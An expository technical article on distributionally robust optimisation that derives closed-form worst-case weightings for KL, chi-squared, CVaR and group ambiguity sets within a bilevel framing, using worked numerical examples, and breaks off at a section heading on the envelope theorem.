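# Bilevel reformulations of distributionally robust optimisation: closed-form inner solutions, hyper-gradients and constraint-based conversions

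## Training against a worst-case distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making a decision, or fitting a model, when the exact probability distribution of the data is unknown. It minimises the highest expected loss across a set of plausible distributions. The method comes from operations research. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat his paper as arguably the first on DRO. In machine learning, the decision is a vector of model parameters, and DRO is used because the data a model is applied to may differ from its training data.

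This protection requires extra computation. Finding the worst distribution is itself an optimisation problem, and its solution can change whenever the parameters change, so each training step contains a second problem.

### From the average loss to the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, z_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model parameters, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the $n$ training examples, and $\ell(\theta,z_i)$ is the loss on example $i$.

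A model can have a low average loss and still do badly on a small group. For example, if model A has a loss of 0.1 on 95 per cent of the data and 3 on the other 5 per cent, its average loss is 0.245. If model B has a loss of 0.3 on all the data, ordinary training favours A because its average is lower. But if the two groups turn up equally often in use, A's average rises to 1.55 while B's stays at 0.3. Even a small shift is enough to make B better on average, since the smaller group's share only has to rise from 5 per cent to just above about 7 per cent.

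Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put the general point this way: a method that optimises an expected loss assumes that the distribution is known, and its solutions can be sensitive to errors in that assumption. Statisticians know the effect as overfitting, decision analysts as the optimizer's curse. An older remedy, robust optimisation, drops probabilities altogether and guards against the single worst outcome, which can make it far too cautious. DRO sits between the two. Its objective is

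$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}} \ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta, Z)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set, meaning the set of distributions the model must be prepared for, $Q$ is one distribution in it, and $\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}$ is the average over data $Z$ drawn from $Q$. The minimisation over $\theta$ is the outer problem and the maximisation over $Q$ is the inner problem. When $Q$ can only put weights on the existing examples, it reduces to a list of non-negative numbers $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that sum to one, and the objective becomes

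$$\min_\theta \ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,\ell(\theta,z_i)$$

Suppose there are three training examples whose losses at the current parameters are 1, 2 and 4. Each has a nominal weight of one third, so the average loss is 7/3, or 2.333. If the ambiguity set contains only the nominal weights, the robust loss equals this average. If it contains every possible weighting, the worst one puts all the weight on the third example, and the robust loss is 4, as in robust optimisation. The interesting sets lie between these extremes and might include weights such as (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which give a loss of 2.75.

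### Which distributions to include

Scarf's kind of ambiguity set fixes a few moments, such as the mean and variance, and admits every distribution that matches them. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set keeps implausible members even when there is plenty of data to rule them out. Newer work mostly starts from a nominal distribution $\hat P$, usually the training data with equal weights, and admits every distribution within a chosen distance $\rho$ of it, called the radius. With a radius of zero, the method is ordinary training.

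What such a set contains depends heavily on the distance. One family of distances, the $\phi$-divergences, compares the weights themselves. For $n$ equally weighted examples they take the form

$$D_\phi(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(n p_i)$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function that is zero at 1. Choosing $\phi(s)=s\log s - s+1$ gives the KL divergence, and $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence (some authors halve it). The weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) lie at a KL divergence of 0.059 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.125 from the nominal ones, so they belong to any chi-squared set with a radius of at least 0.125. They are not quite the worst weights in the smallest such set.

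Both of these divergences become infinite if a distribution puts any mass where the nominal distribution has none, so sets built on them only reweight the training examples. Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence, however, gives a distance that stays finite when some mass lands on unseen points, so pure reweighting then requires an extra condition. Kuhn and colleagues call the result a restricted set, and they count the group version of DRO, due to Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang, as a case of it. Group DRO weights whole groups of examples. If any group weighting is allowed, the objective is the loss of the worst-off group, which is 3 for Model A above and 0.3 for Model B.

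Reweighting can make rare examples common, but it can't produce a kind of example that the training set lacks. In the three-example case, no reweighting raises the loss above 4.

Sets based on the Wasserstein distance allow the worst case to shift the data points themselves, for example by slightly blurring photographs instead of only giving more weight to the night-time ones. The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability mass, and the cost function determines which moves are possible. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe one cost function that equals the squared distance between inputs when the labels agree and is infinite when they differ, so the worst case can alter inputs but never labels. A Wasserstein set can also include reweightings, since shifting weight from one example to another counts as moving probability mass over the distance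 between them.

### Capping the distance or charging for it

The inner problem comes in two forms. The constrained form caps the distance $D$ from the nominal distribution:

$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho} \ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]$$

The penalised form has no cap. It subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the distance from the loss:

$$\max_{Q} \ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)] - \lambda D(Q,\hat P)\Big\}$$

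In the running example, with the chi-squared divergence and $\lambda=2$, the weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) score 2.75 − 2 × 0.125 = 2.5, which is higher than the nominal weights' score of 2.333. At $\lambda=4$ the same weights score only 2.25, which is lower than the nominal score, although a smaller shift from the nominal weights would still score above 2.333.

The two forms are closely related because $\lambda$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier on the cap. Rahimian and Mehrotra state the exact relation for transport distances, using a theorem of Blanchet and Murthy. For fixed parameters, the constrained worst case equals the minimum over $\lambda\ge 0$ of the sum of $\lambda\rho$ and the penalised worst case. Every constrained problem of this type therefore contains a penalised problem, but the right $\lambda$ must still be found.

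A fixed radius and a fixed $\lambda$ still behave differently in training. Suppose the three losses double to 2, 4 and 8. Under a fixed radius the worst-case weights stay the same, since doubling every loss doesn't change which weights are worst. Under a fixed $\lambda$ the weights move further from the nominal ones, because the gain from moving doubles while the penalty doesn't change. As the losses fall, the level of caution therefore drifts under a fixed $\lambda$, and the $\lambda$ that corresponds to a fixed radius drifts too.

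### Robust training as a bilevel problem

An optimisation problem with another one inside it is a bilevel problem. The idea goes back to Stackelberg's model of two competing firms, in which a leader sets its output knowing that a follower will respond in its own best interest. Gould, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization*, write the general form as

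$$\min_{x} \ f^U(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\in\arg\min_{y'} f^L(x,y')$$

with $x$ the outer variable, $y$ the inner variable, and $f^U$ and $f^L$ the objectives of the outer (upper) and inner (lower) problems. In general those objectives have nothing to do with each other.

Robust training is a bilevel problem in which the upper and lower objectives are the same function with opposite signs. Let the upper variable $x$ be the parameters $\theta$, and let the lower variable $y$ be the distribution $Q$, restricted to the ambiguity set. Let $F(\theta,Q)$ be the expected loss, and set $f^U=F$ and $f^L=-F$. Minimising $-F$ over $Q$ is the same as maximising $F$, so the inner problem returns a worst-case distribution $Q^*(\theta)$. The outer problem then minimises $F(\theta,Q^*(\theta))$, which equals the robust objective $\max_Q F(\theta,Q)$.

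The special case is easier than the general one in at least one respect. When an ordinary bilevel problem has several inner solutions, the outer objective may depend on which one the algorithm finds. Here the robust loss is the same for all of them, because they all give the same value of $F$, which is also the outer objective.

Robust training looks quite unlike the bilevel problems that most machine learning researchers meet. *Gradient-based Bi-level Optimization for Deep Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys uses such as tuning the strength of a regulariser, where the inner problem fits the model to the training set and the outer problem scores it on a validation set. The model parameters are the inner variable in that setting but the outer variable in robust training, where the inner variable may be just one weight per example. Chen and colleagues find few problems in which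 both levels share a formula and the outer variable also appears directly in the outer objective. They suspect this is because people can usually update the two variables jointly or in turn, without a bilevel formulation.

It is easy to lose the shared objective, though, by computing weights from the penalised form and then training the model on the weighted loss alone, without the penalty. In the example with $\lambda=2$, at the weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), the inner objective would be 2.5 and the outer objective 2.75. Because the two levels now have different objectives, the problem is a general bilevel one.

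### Three routes and their reputations

Gould and colleagues sort the methods for bilevel problems into three approaches and attach a warning to each.

The closed-form approach finds an explicit formula $y^*(x)$ for the inner solution and substitutes it into the outer objective, which leaves the single-level problem of minimising $f^U(x,y^*(x))$. Such a formula may not exist, and even if it does, the single-level problem may still be hard to solve.

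The constraint-based approach replaces the inner problem with equations or inequalities that guarantee optimality, such as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for a convex problem, and then optimises over $x$ and $y$ together. These conditions can be hard to write down, and the resulting problem may be non-convex even when the inner problem is convex.

The gradient route needs no formula. It solves the inner problem numerically at the current $x$ and then takes a step down the hyper-gradient,

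$$\nabla_x f^U(x,y^*) + J(x)^\top\,\nabla_y f^U(x,y^*)$$

where the matrix $J(x)$, the derivative of $y^*(x)$, measures how the inner solution moves when $x$ moves. Computing $J(x)$ exactly means inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective, which has a row and a column for every inner variable. Gould and colleagues say this could be expensive at scale, but they also soften the point. One inversion serves all the outer parameters at once, and in a video-recognition problem a crude diagonal approximation still gave a direction that reduced the loss.

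Jiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous Distributed Bilevel Optimization*, adopt the scheme but describe the drawbacks in stronger terms. They say that an analytical inner solution is "often very difficult, if not impossible" to find, and that replacing the inner problem with constraints tends to introduce a large number of them. Their own algorithm treats the inner problem as a constraint and approximates it with cutting planes. Yang and Jiao later applied the scheme to robust optimisation with Ma (2025), in *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning*. They forecast mobile network traffic with a model that many clients, some of them malicious, train jointly without pooling their data. Reviewing earlier work, they write that closed-form inner solutions are difficult to find and that hyper-gradients are computationally intensive.

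Both statements are plausible for bilevel problems in general, but they still need testing for robust training. They come from a theory in which the two objectives are unrelated and the inner variable may be an entire neural network. The experiments of Ma and colleagues cover forecasting accuracy, malicious clients and training time, so they don't show whether the statements hold for robust training.

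Ma and colleagues' own method does not fit the first claim well. They define a Wasserstein worst case for each client, but they replace the inner problem of finding it with a closed-form upper bound. This bound is the average loss plus the radius times the loss function's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change as the data move. Because it is an upper bound, it may be more conservative than the true worst case. Kuhn and colleagues also devote a section of their survey to analytical solutions of the inner problem.

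Specialists in robust optimisation tend to divide the field differently. Rahimian and Mehrotra name two main approaches, which both introduce an extra variable $t$ and rewrite the robust problem as minimising $t$ subject to $t \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]$ for every $Q$ in the ambiguity set. This usually gives infinitely many constraints. The dual method, which most papers use, replaces the inner maximum with a minimum over multipliers that has the same value, so that both levels become one minimisation. The cutting-surface method solves the problem for a handful of distributions, looks for another that violates the constraint, adds it and repeats. The two methods can be combined. Kuhn and colleagues report that most numerical methods dualise the inner problem first, then handle the remaining constraints with techniques such as cutting planes, random sampling of the constraints, or first-order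 updates that need less computation.

In the three-way scheme, both methods belong to the constraint route. The dual method also fits the closed-form route whenever the optimal multipliers have a closed-form expression. The closed-form and gradient routes overlap too, since Chen and colleagues list closed-form updates as one of four ways to compute a hyper-gradient.

Another family, saddle-point methods, fits the scheme badly. These methods alternate a descent step in the parameters with an ascent step in the example weights, and they never solve the inner problem exactly. Rahimian and Mehrotra called the literature on such numerical methods small in 2022, but two years later Kuhn and colleagues listed many for divergence-based sets. Saddle-point methods are closest to the gradient route because they use gradients, but they leave out $J(x)$, the term that gives that route its reputation for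 heavy computation.

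## Closed-form worst cases that reweight the data

In the most common kind of robust training, the ambiguity set contains only reweightings of the training examples. Jiao and colleagues warn that closed-form inner solutions are hard to find, but this warning does not apply here.

For fixed parameters $\theta$, the inner problem depends on the model only through the $n$ losses $\ell_i = \ell(\theta,z_i)$, to which it assigns weights $p_i$. The expected loss $\sum_i p_i\ell_i$ is linear in the weights and the divergence is convex in them, so the penalised inner objective is concave and any local maximum is global. This holds even when the model is a neural network and the outer problem is therefore non-convex.

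The solution comes from a Lagrangian. Add a multiplier $\mu$ for the requirement that the weights sum to one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\ell_i-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(np_i)-\mu\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n p_i-1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives

$$\phi'(np_i)=\frac{\ell_i-\mu}{\lambda}$$

Each example's weight therefore depends on its loss and on the shared number $\mu$. If the equation has no non-negative solution for an example, its weight is zero. The choice of $\phi$ determines how steeply the weight rises with the loss.

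### KL divergence: exponential weights

For the KL divergence, $\phi'(s)=\log s$. Writing $\tau$ (the temperature) for the penalty multiplier $\lambda$, the equation becomes $np_i=e^{(\ell_i-\mu)/\tau}$. The factor containing $\mu$ is the same for every example, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

To get the optimal value, note that $\log(np_i)=\ell_i/\tau-\log m$, where $m$ is the mean of $e^{\ell_j/\tau}$ over the data. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(np_i)$ under the weights $p$, so it equals the expected loss divided by $\tau$, minus $\log m$. Multiplying by $\tau$ and subtracting from the expected loss leaves

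$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)$$

For the running example with losses 1, 2 and 4 and $\tau=1$, the exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 54.598. The weights are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, the worst-case expected loss is 3.646, and the penalised value is 3.071. The gap of 0.574 equals the KL divergence because $\tau=1$. A higher temperature makes the weights more even. At $\tau=2$ they are 0.140, 0.231 and 0.629, and the penalised value falls to 2.732. The penalised value tends to the ordinary average of 2.333 as $\tau$ goes to infinity, and to the maximum of 4 as $\tau$ falls to zero.

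The constrained form takes one more step. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed that the worst case over a KL ball of radius $\rho$ equals

$$\min_{\tau\ge0}\ \Big\{\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)+\tau\rho\Big\}$$

The worst-case weights are still exponential, but $\tau$ is now unknown. The expression is convex in $\tau$, so a one-dimensional search finds the minimum, in practice by adjusting $\tau$ until the KL divergence of the weights equals the radius. In the example, a radius of 0.1 gives $\tau\approx2.83$, weights of 0.188, 0.268 and 0.544, and a worst-case loss of 2.899.

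The minimum can also lie at $\tau=0$. Hu and Hong proved that this happens exactly when the highest loss is finite, has nominal probability $\kappa>0$, and $\rho\ge\log(1/\kappa)$. The ball is then large enough to contain the distribution that puts all its mass on the highest loss. If exactly one of $n$ equally weighted examples has the highest loss, the threshold is $\log n$, which is about 1.099 for three examples and 13.8 for a million.

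An algorithm can also skip the separate search and minimise over $\theta$ and $\tau$ together. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the joint problem is convex too. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) expresses the joint problem with exponential-cone constraints, which some general-purpose convex solvers accept.

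Heavy-tailed losses are a problem for the KL ball. If the mean of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ under the nominal distribution is infinite for every $\tau$, the worst-case expected loss is infinite however small the radius. On a finite training set, the formula still returns a number no larger than the highest observed loss, but that number doesn't converge as the data set grows. Hu and Hong showed that the Hellinger and total variation distances have the same weakness, and noted that heavy tails are common in financial risk management.

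### Chi-squared divergence: linear weights

With $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$ the derivative is $2(s-1)$, and the general equation becomes $np_i=1+(\ell_i-\mu)/(2\lambda)$. For the weights to sum to one, $\mu$ must be the average loss $\bar\ell$. So, as long as no weight is negative,

$$p_i=\frac1n\Big(1+\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{2\lambda}\Big)$$

These weights raise the expected loss by $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(2\lambda)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ is the variance of the losses across the data. They cost $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(4\lambda)$ in penalty, so the penalised value is

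$$\bar\ell+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{4\lambda}$$

Robust training with this penalty is therefore ordinary training plus a term that penalises uneven losses. The three example losses have a variance of 14/9, or 1.556. At $\lambda=2$ the weights are 0.222, 0.306 and 0.472, and the value is 2.528, slightly above the 2.5 obtained earlier with weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

The formula fails when an example's loss is more than $2\lambda$ below the average, because its weight would be negative. At $\lambda=1/2$ it gives the first example a weight of −0.111. The correct solution sets that weight to zero and recomputes $\mu$ so that the others still sum to one:

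$$p_i=\frac1n\max\Big\{0,\ 1+\frac{\ell_i-\mu}{2\lambda}\Big\}$$

Here $\mu$ rises from 2.333 to 2.5 and the weights become 0, 0.167 and 0.833. The true value is 3.083, while the variance formula gives 3.111. The formula overestimates the value because it allows negative weights, which no probability distribution has. Once some weights are zero, finding $\mu$ requires sorting the losses or running a one-dimensional search.

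For a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, the corresponding value is the mean plus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$, again provided no weight is negative. At a radius of 0.125 this is 2.774, compared with 2.75 for the weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) on the edge of the same ball. Another formula covers both cases, with or without zero weights. In the notation used here, the one that Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, use for this ball is

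$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\ell_i-\eta\}^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}$$

The minimising $\eta$ is a cut-off. Examples with losses below it get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far their losses exceed it.

### CVaR: a cap on each weight

CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, comes from an even simpler ambiguity set, with no divergence penalty and only an upper limit of $1/(\alpha n)$ on each weight. The expected loss is linear in the weights, so the best response is to sort the examples from highest to lowest loss and give each one the maximum weight until the total reaches one. The last example to receive weight may get less than the maximum.

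With three examples and $\alpha=1/2$, each weight is capped at 2/3. The loss of 4 gets weight 2/3, the loss of 2 gets the remaining 1/3, and the loss of 1 gets zero. The worst-case loss is 3.333.

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives the same number without listing the weights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\ \Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\ell_i-\eta\}\Big\}$$

For any number $\eta$, the expected loss equals $\eta+\sum_i p_i(\ell_i-\eta)$ because the weights sum to one. Dropping the negative terms and raising each remaining weight to its cap cannot decrease this sum, and the result is the expression in braces, which is therefore an upper bound for every $\eta$. The bound is exact when $\eta$ is the loss at which the weights, assigned from the largest loss down, reach a total of one. In the example this loss is 2, and the formula gives $2+2\times\frac23=3.333$, while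 $\eta=1$ and $\eta=3$ both give 3.667. The formula can be written as a linear program when the losses are linear in the parameters.

CVaR also gives an upper bound on the average loss of groups that nobody has labelled. If the smallest group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, spreading all the weight evenly over any one group stays within the cap, so CVaR is at least as high as every group's average loss. Zhai and colleagues use this argument to justify training with CVaR or chi-squared sets when group membership is unknown.

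KL, chi-squared and CVaR weights all belong to a family of divergences with one parameter $k$, called the Cressie-Read family. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive its dual for $1<k\le2$. The weights are proportional to

$$\max\{0,\ell_i-\eta\}^{1/(k-1)}$$

so they are linear above the cut-off at $k=2$, the chi-squared case. As $k$ falls towards 1 they approach the exponential KL weights. At the other extreme, Zhai and colleagues note that an infinite $k$ gives CVaR, whose weights are flat above the cut-off.

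### Known groups: all the weight on the worst one

The expected loss is also linear in the weights of labelled groups. If the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, the maximum is at a corner of the set, where one group has all the weight. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest group loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, chose not to pick the worst group at each step, although it is easy to find. An earlier algorithm did so, and they found it unstable in some settings. When two groups have nearly equal losses, a tiny change in the parameters or noise in a small sample can switch all the weight from one group to the other.

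Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta_q$ a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then takes a gradient step in the model parameters, scaled by the group's weight.

If every group's loss were available, the update would multiply each weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell_g}$ and give the exact worst case under a KL penalty, with the previous weights as the nominal distribution and $\tau=1/\eta_q$. Suppose the running example has three groups with average losses of 1, 2 and 4. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 0.1, one update gives 0.289, 0.320 and 0.391. After ten updates at unchanged losses, the weights are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, the same as the KL weights at $\tau=1$. Further updates would move them towards the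 corner, where the third group has all the weight.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the averaged parameters after $T$ steps. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ and grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. For the same number of passes over the data, their algorithm's run time was within 5 per cent of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

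Group DRO's measured gains depended heavily on regularisation, meaning anything that stops the model from fitting the training set perfectly. Without extra regularisation, a large network drives the training loss close to zero in every group, so reweighting the losses has almost no effect. When the task was to predict hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1 per cent test accuracy on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO rose to 86.7 per cent and ordinary training fell to 37.8 per cent.

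After tuning each method separately, they obtained the test accuracies below. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "Upweighting" means sampling every group equally often throughout training.

| Data set | Worst group: ordinary training | Worst group: upweighting | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ordinary training | Average: group DRO |
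|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Fixed weights gave most of the gain on the two image tasks, so the case for adaptive weights rests mainly on MultiNLI. Fixed weights also have a theoretical limitation. Under mild conditions, some fixed weighting always has the robust solution among its minimisers if the losses are convex, but there may be no such weighting if they are non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted average leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

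### An explicit reformulation for discrete problems

The same derivations apply outside machine learning, where a decision may face a short list of possible outcomes instead of a training set. Shida and Ito (2025), in *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, consider $m$ outcomes. Outcome $i$ costs $J(x,i)$ under decision $x$ and has a reference probability $p_0(i)$, which must be positive. They write $r_i$ for the ratio of the new probability to the reference one and study two ambiguity sets:

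- The weighted L2 ball requires $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[(r_i-1)^2]}\le d$. This is a chi-squared ball of radius $d^2$.
- The density-ratio ball requires $r_i\le1+d$ for every outcome. This is the CVaR set with $\alpha=1/(1+d)$.

For the L2 ball, the Lagrangian turns the inner maximum into a minimum over two scalars, $\lambda>0$ and $s$, of

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\Big[\max\Big\{0,\frac{J(x,i)+2\lambda-s}{2\lambda}\Big\}^2\Big]+\lambda(d^2-1)+s$$

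The fraction is the chi-squared weight from above, cut off at zero. In the limiting case $\lambda=0$, which needs separate treatment, the worst case is the highest cost. Since both levels are now minimisations, one solver can minimise over $x$, $\lambda$ and $s$ together. If the costs are convex and continuously differentiable in $x$, so is this objective wherever $\lambda$ is positive.

For the density-ratio ball, the reformulation introduces one multiplier for each of the $m$ outcomes, in an exponential expression that is as smooth as the cost function. Minimising over these multipliers recovers the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, which has kinks. Keeping the problem smooth therefore requires treating the multipliers as $m$ extra variables.

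Shida and Ito also show when the L2 worst case reduces to the mean cost plus $d$ standard deviations. They require the highest cost to exceed that sum and the lowest cost to exceed the mean minus $1/d$ standard deviations. The second condition implies the first, because the variance can't exceed the product of the distances from the mean to the highest and lowest costs. In the running example, the second condition holds when $d$ is below 0.935. At $d=1$ the short formula gives 3.581 and the exact worst case is 3.577, so breaking the condition slightly causes little error here. They still recommend the version with $\lambda$ and $s$, because the standard deviation may not be convex in the decision.

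In their experiments, they designed random patrol routes for a robot on four maps, each with 50 locations. The decision variables are the probabilities of moving between neighbouring locations, and the cost of a location is the average time the robot takes to reach it. They solved the problems with a general-purpose MATLAB routine and compared the results with a design that minimises the mean cost. The L2 ball gave a standard deviation up to 14 per cent lower, in exchange for a mean up to 3 per cent higher.

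For the density-ratio ball, the largest gain was on map B. The 98 per cent CVaR (the average over the worst 2 per cent) fell from 669.5 steps to 576.6, or about 14 per cent, while the mean rose from 346.1 to 386.3, or about 12 per cent. The paper's text gives the reduction as 69.9 steps, which doesn't match its table. With 50 equally weighted locations, the worst 2 per cent is a single location, so this result is ordinary robust optimisation. A milder setting, which targets the worst quarter of locations, lowered the average time for that quarter by 4 per cent and raised the overall mean by 5 per cent. These experiments confirm that the formulas produce the intended trade-offs. They don't show how much computation the reformulation saves, because they include no timing comparison with other DRO methods.

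### What an exact evaluation costs

All these solutions need the same first step, which is to compute the loss on every one of the $n$ examples. The remaining work is small:

| Ambiguity set | Weights for losses 1, 2 and 4 | Worst-case expected loss | Work after computing the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\tau=1$ | 0.042, 0.114, 0.844 | 3.646 | $n$ exponentials and a sum |
| KL ball, radius 0.1 | 0.188, 0.268, 0.544 | 2.899 | one-dimensional search for $\tau$ |
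| Chi-squared penalty, $\lambda=2$ | 0.222, 0.306, 0.472 | 2.722 | mean of the losses |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\lambda=1/2$ | 0, 0.167, 0.833 | 3.667 | sort, or search for $\mu$ |
| CVaR, $\alpha=1/2$ | 0, 0.333, 0.667 | 3.333 | sort |
| Any mixture, each example its own group | 0, 0, 1 | 4 | maximum |

The sort takes time proportional to $n\log n$, and each step of a search takes one pass over $n$ stored numbers. Neither requires running the model again, so for a neural network, computing the losses over the full dataset takes most of the time. CelebA has 162,770 training examples, so an exact evaluation needs about 1,270 times as many loss computations as an ordinary training step on a batch of 128.

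Zhang and colleagues make the same complaint about many existing DRO algorithms, whose cost per step grows at least linearly with the size of the data set. They work with the dual formula instead, because it is an average over the known training distribution and an algorithm can estimate it from a sample. (Solving the inner problem afresh on each small batch is cheap too, but gives a biased estimate.)

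Some reweighting problems have no such formula. If the nominal distribution is continuous, the KL value contains an expectation of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ that has a closed form only in special cases, such as a linear loss with normally distributed data, where the worst case is another normal distribution with a shifted mean. Otherwise the expectation has to be estimated by sampling. Extra restrictions on the weights can also make the simple solution invalid. Hu and Hong considered adding upper and lower limits on the density ratio to a KL ball, partly to deal with heavy tails, and their preliminary work suggested that solving the restricted problem may require simulation.

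### Outliers and wrong labels

Without group labels, an example's weight depends only on how its loss compares with the losses of the other examples. A mislabelled photograph and a correctly labelled photograph of a rare kind get the same weight if they have the same loss. Robust training is meant to help the model with the rare photograph, but it also pushes the model to fit the wrong label.

KL weights are especially prone to this because they grow exponentially with the loss. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one mislabelled example has a loss of 10. With a KL penalty at $\tau=1$, the mislabelled example gets 89 per cent of the weight. A chi-squared penalty with $\lambda=1/2$, which is almost the same penalty for small shifts, gives it 1 per cent, and CVaR at $\alpha=1/2$ gives it 0.2 per cent. The constrained form limits the effect. In a KL ball of radius 0.1, the mislabelled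 example gets 3.7 per cent, which is still 37 times its nominal weight.

The milder sets also have problems in practice. Zhai and colleagues trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using ordinary training, CVaR and chi-squared DRO. Both robust methods had lower test accuracy than ordinary training, on average and in the worst demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under an ordinary model. On the remaining data, the robust methods became stable and performed well.

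High-loss examples need not be outliers, so removing a fifth of the data by loss may delete the hard cases that DRO is meant to handle. *Contextures* (2025), which presents the same experiment, raises this objection and accepts that not all the removed examples are outliers. Zhai and colleagues' second test is more convincing because they introduced known errors by randomly flipping 20 per cent of the labels in the cleaned data. This harmed ordinary training slightly and both robust methods badly. They did not test KL weights, but the exponential formula gives no reason to expect them to do better.

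Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and computes the worst case over the rest, so it concentrates on the next-worst examples. In tests on COMPAS, CelebA and a data set of online comments, it improved both accuracy and stability. Formally, DORO assumes the most favourable choice of which examples are contaminated, then the least favourable reweighting of the remainder. Kuhn and colleagues make the related point that optimising for the best distribution in an ambiguity set, instead of the worst, reproduces many estimators from robust statistics.

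Choosing $\epsilon$ is difficult because it should be at least as large as the true share of bad data, which is usually unknown, but a large value removes genuine rare cases. If $\epsilon=1/3$ in the running example, DORO drops the loss of 4, and CVaR at $\alpha=1/2$ falls from 3.333 to 2. This is an improvement if the third example is mislabelled, but a serious mistake if it represents a real minority. Outliers also affect methods that avoid strict worst cases. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) develops a smoother criterion, finds that it still tends to overemphasise outliers, and adds a similar filter.

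Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that bad training data and shifts in the population should be treated separately, because the first arise before the model is fitted and the second afterwards, and one ambiguity set around the contaminated data describes both poorly. They use a Wasserstein set for the later shift, avoiding divergence-based sets such as CVaR because these amplify extreme points, and limit the influence of the bad data with techniques from robust statistics. If an adversary has replaced a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples, their method estimates the true robust loss with an error proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, assuming the clean data have bounded covariance. The guarantee covers linear predictors with convex losses that grow at most linearly, so it doesn't extend to neural networks.

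Group labels partly protect against mislabelled examples. A wrong label in a large group has little influence, because the group's weight depends on its average loss and is spread over all its members. A wrong label in a small group can still have a large influence. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training examples, and if it is the worst group, each of its examples, correctly labelled or not, can reach about 86 times its nominal weight.

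## When the worst case can be held fixed in the gradient

In standard robust training, an algorithm can compute the worst-case weights, treat them as constants and differentiate the weighted loss to get the exact gradient of the robust loss. This works even though the weights depend on the losses and so change with every update of the model. The implicit term, which contains the derivative of the weights and makes general bilevel problems computationally demanding, is zero in this case.

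### The envelope theorem

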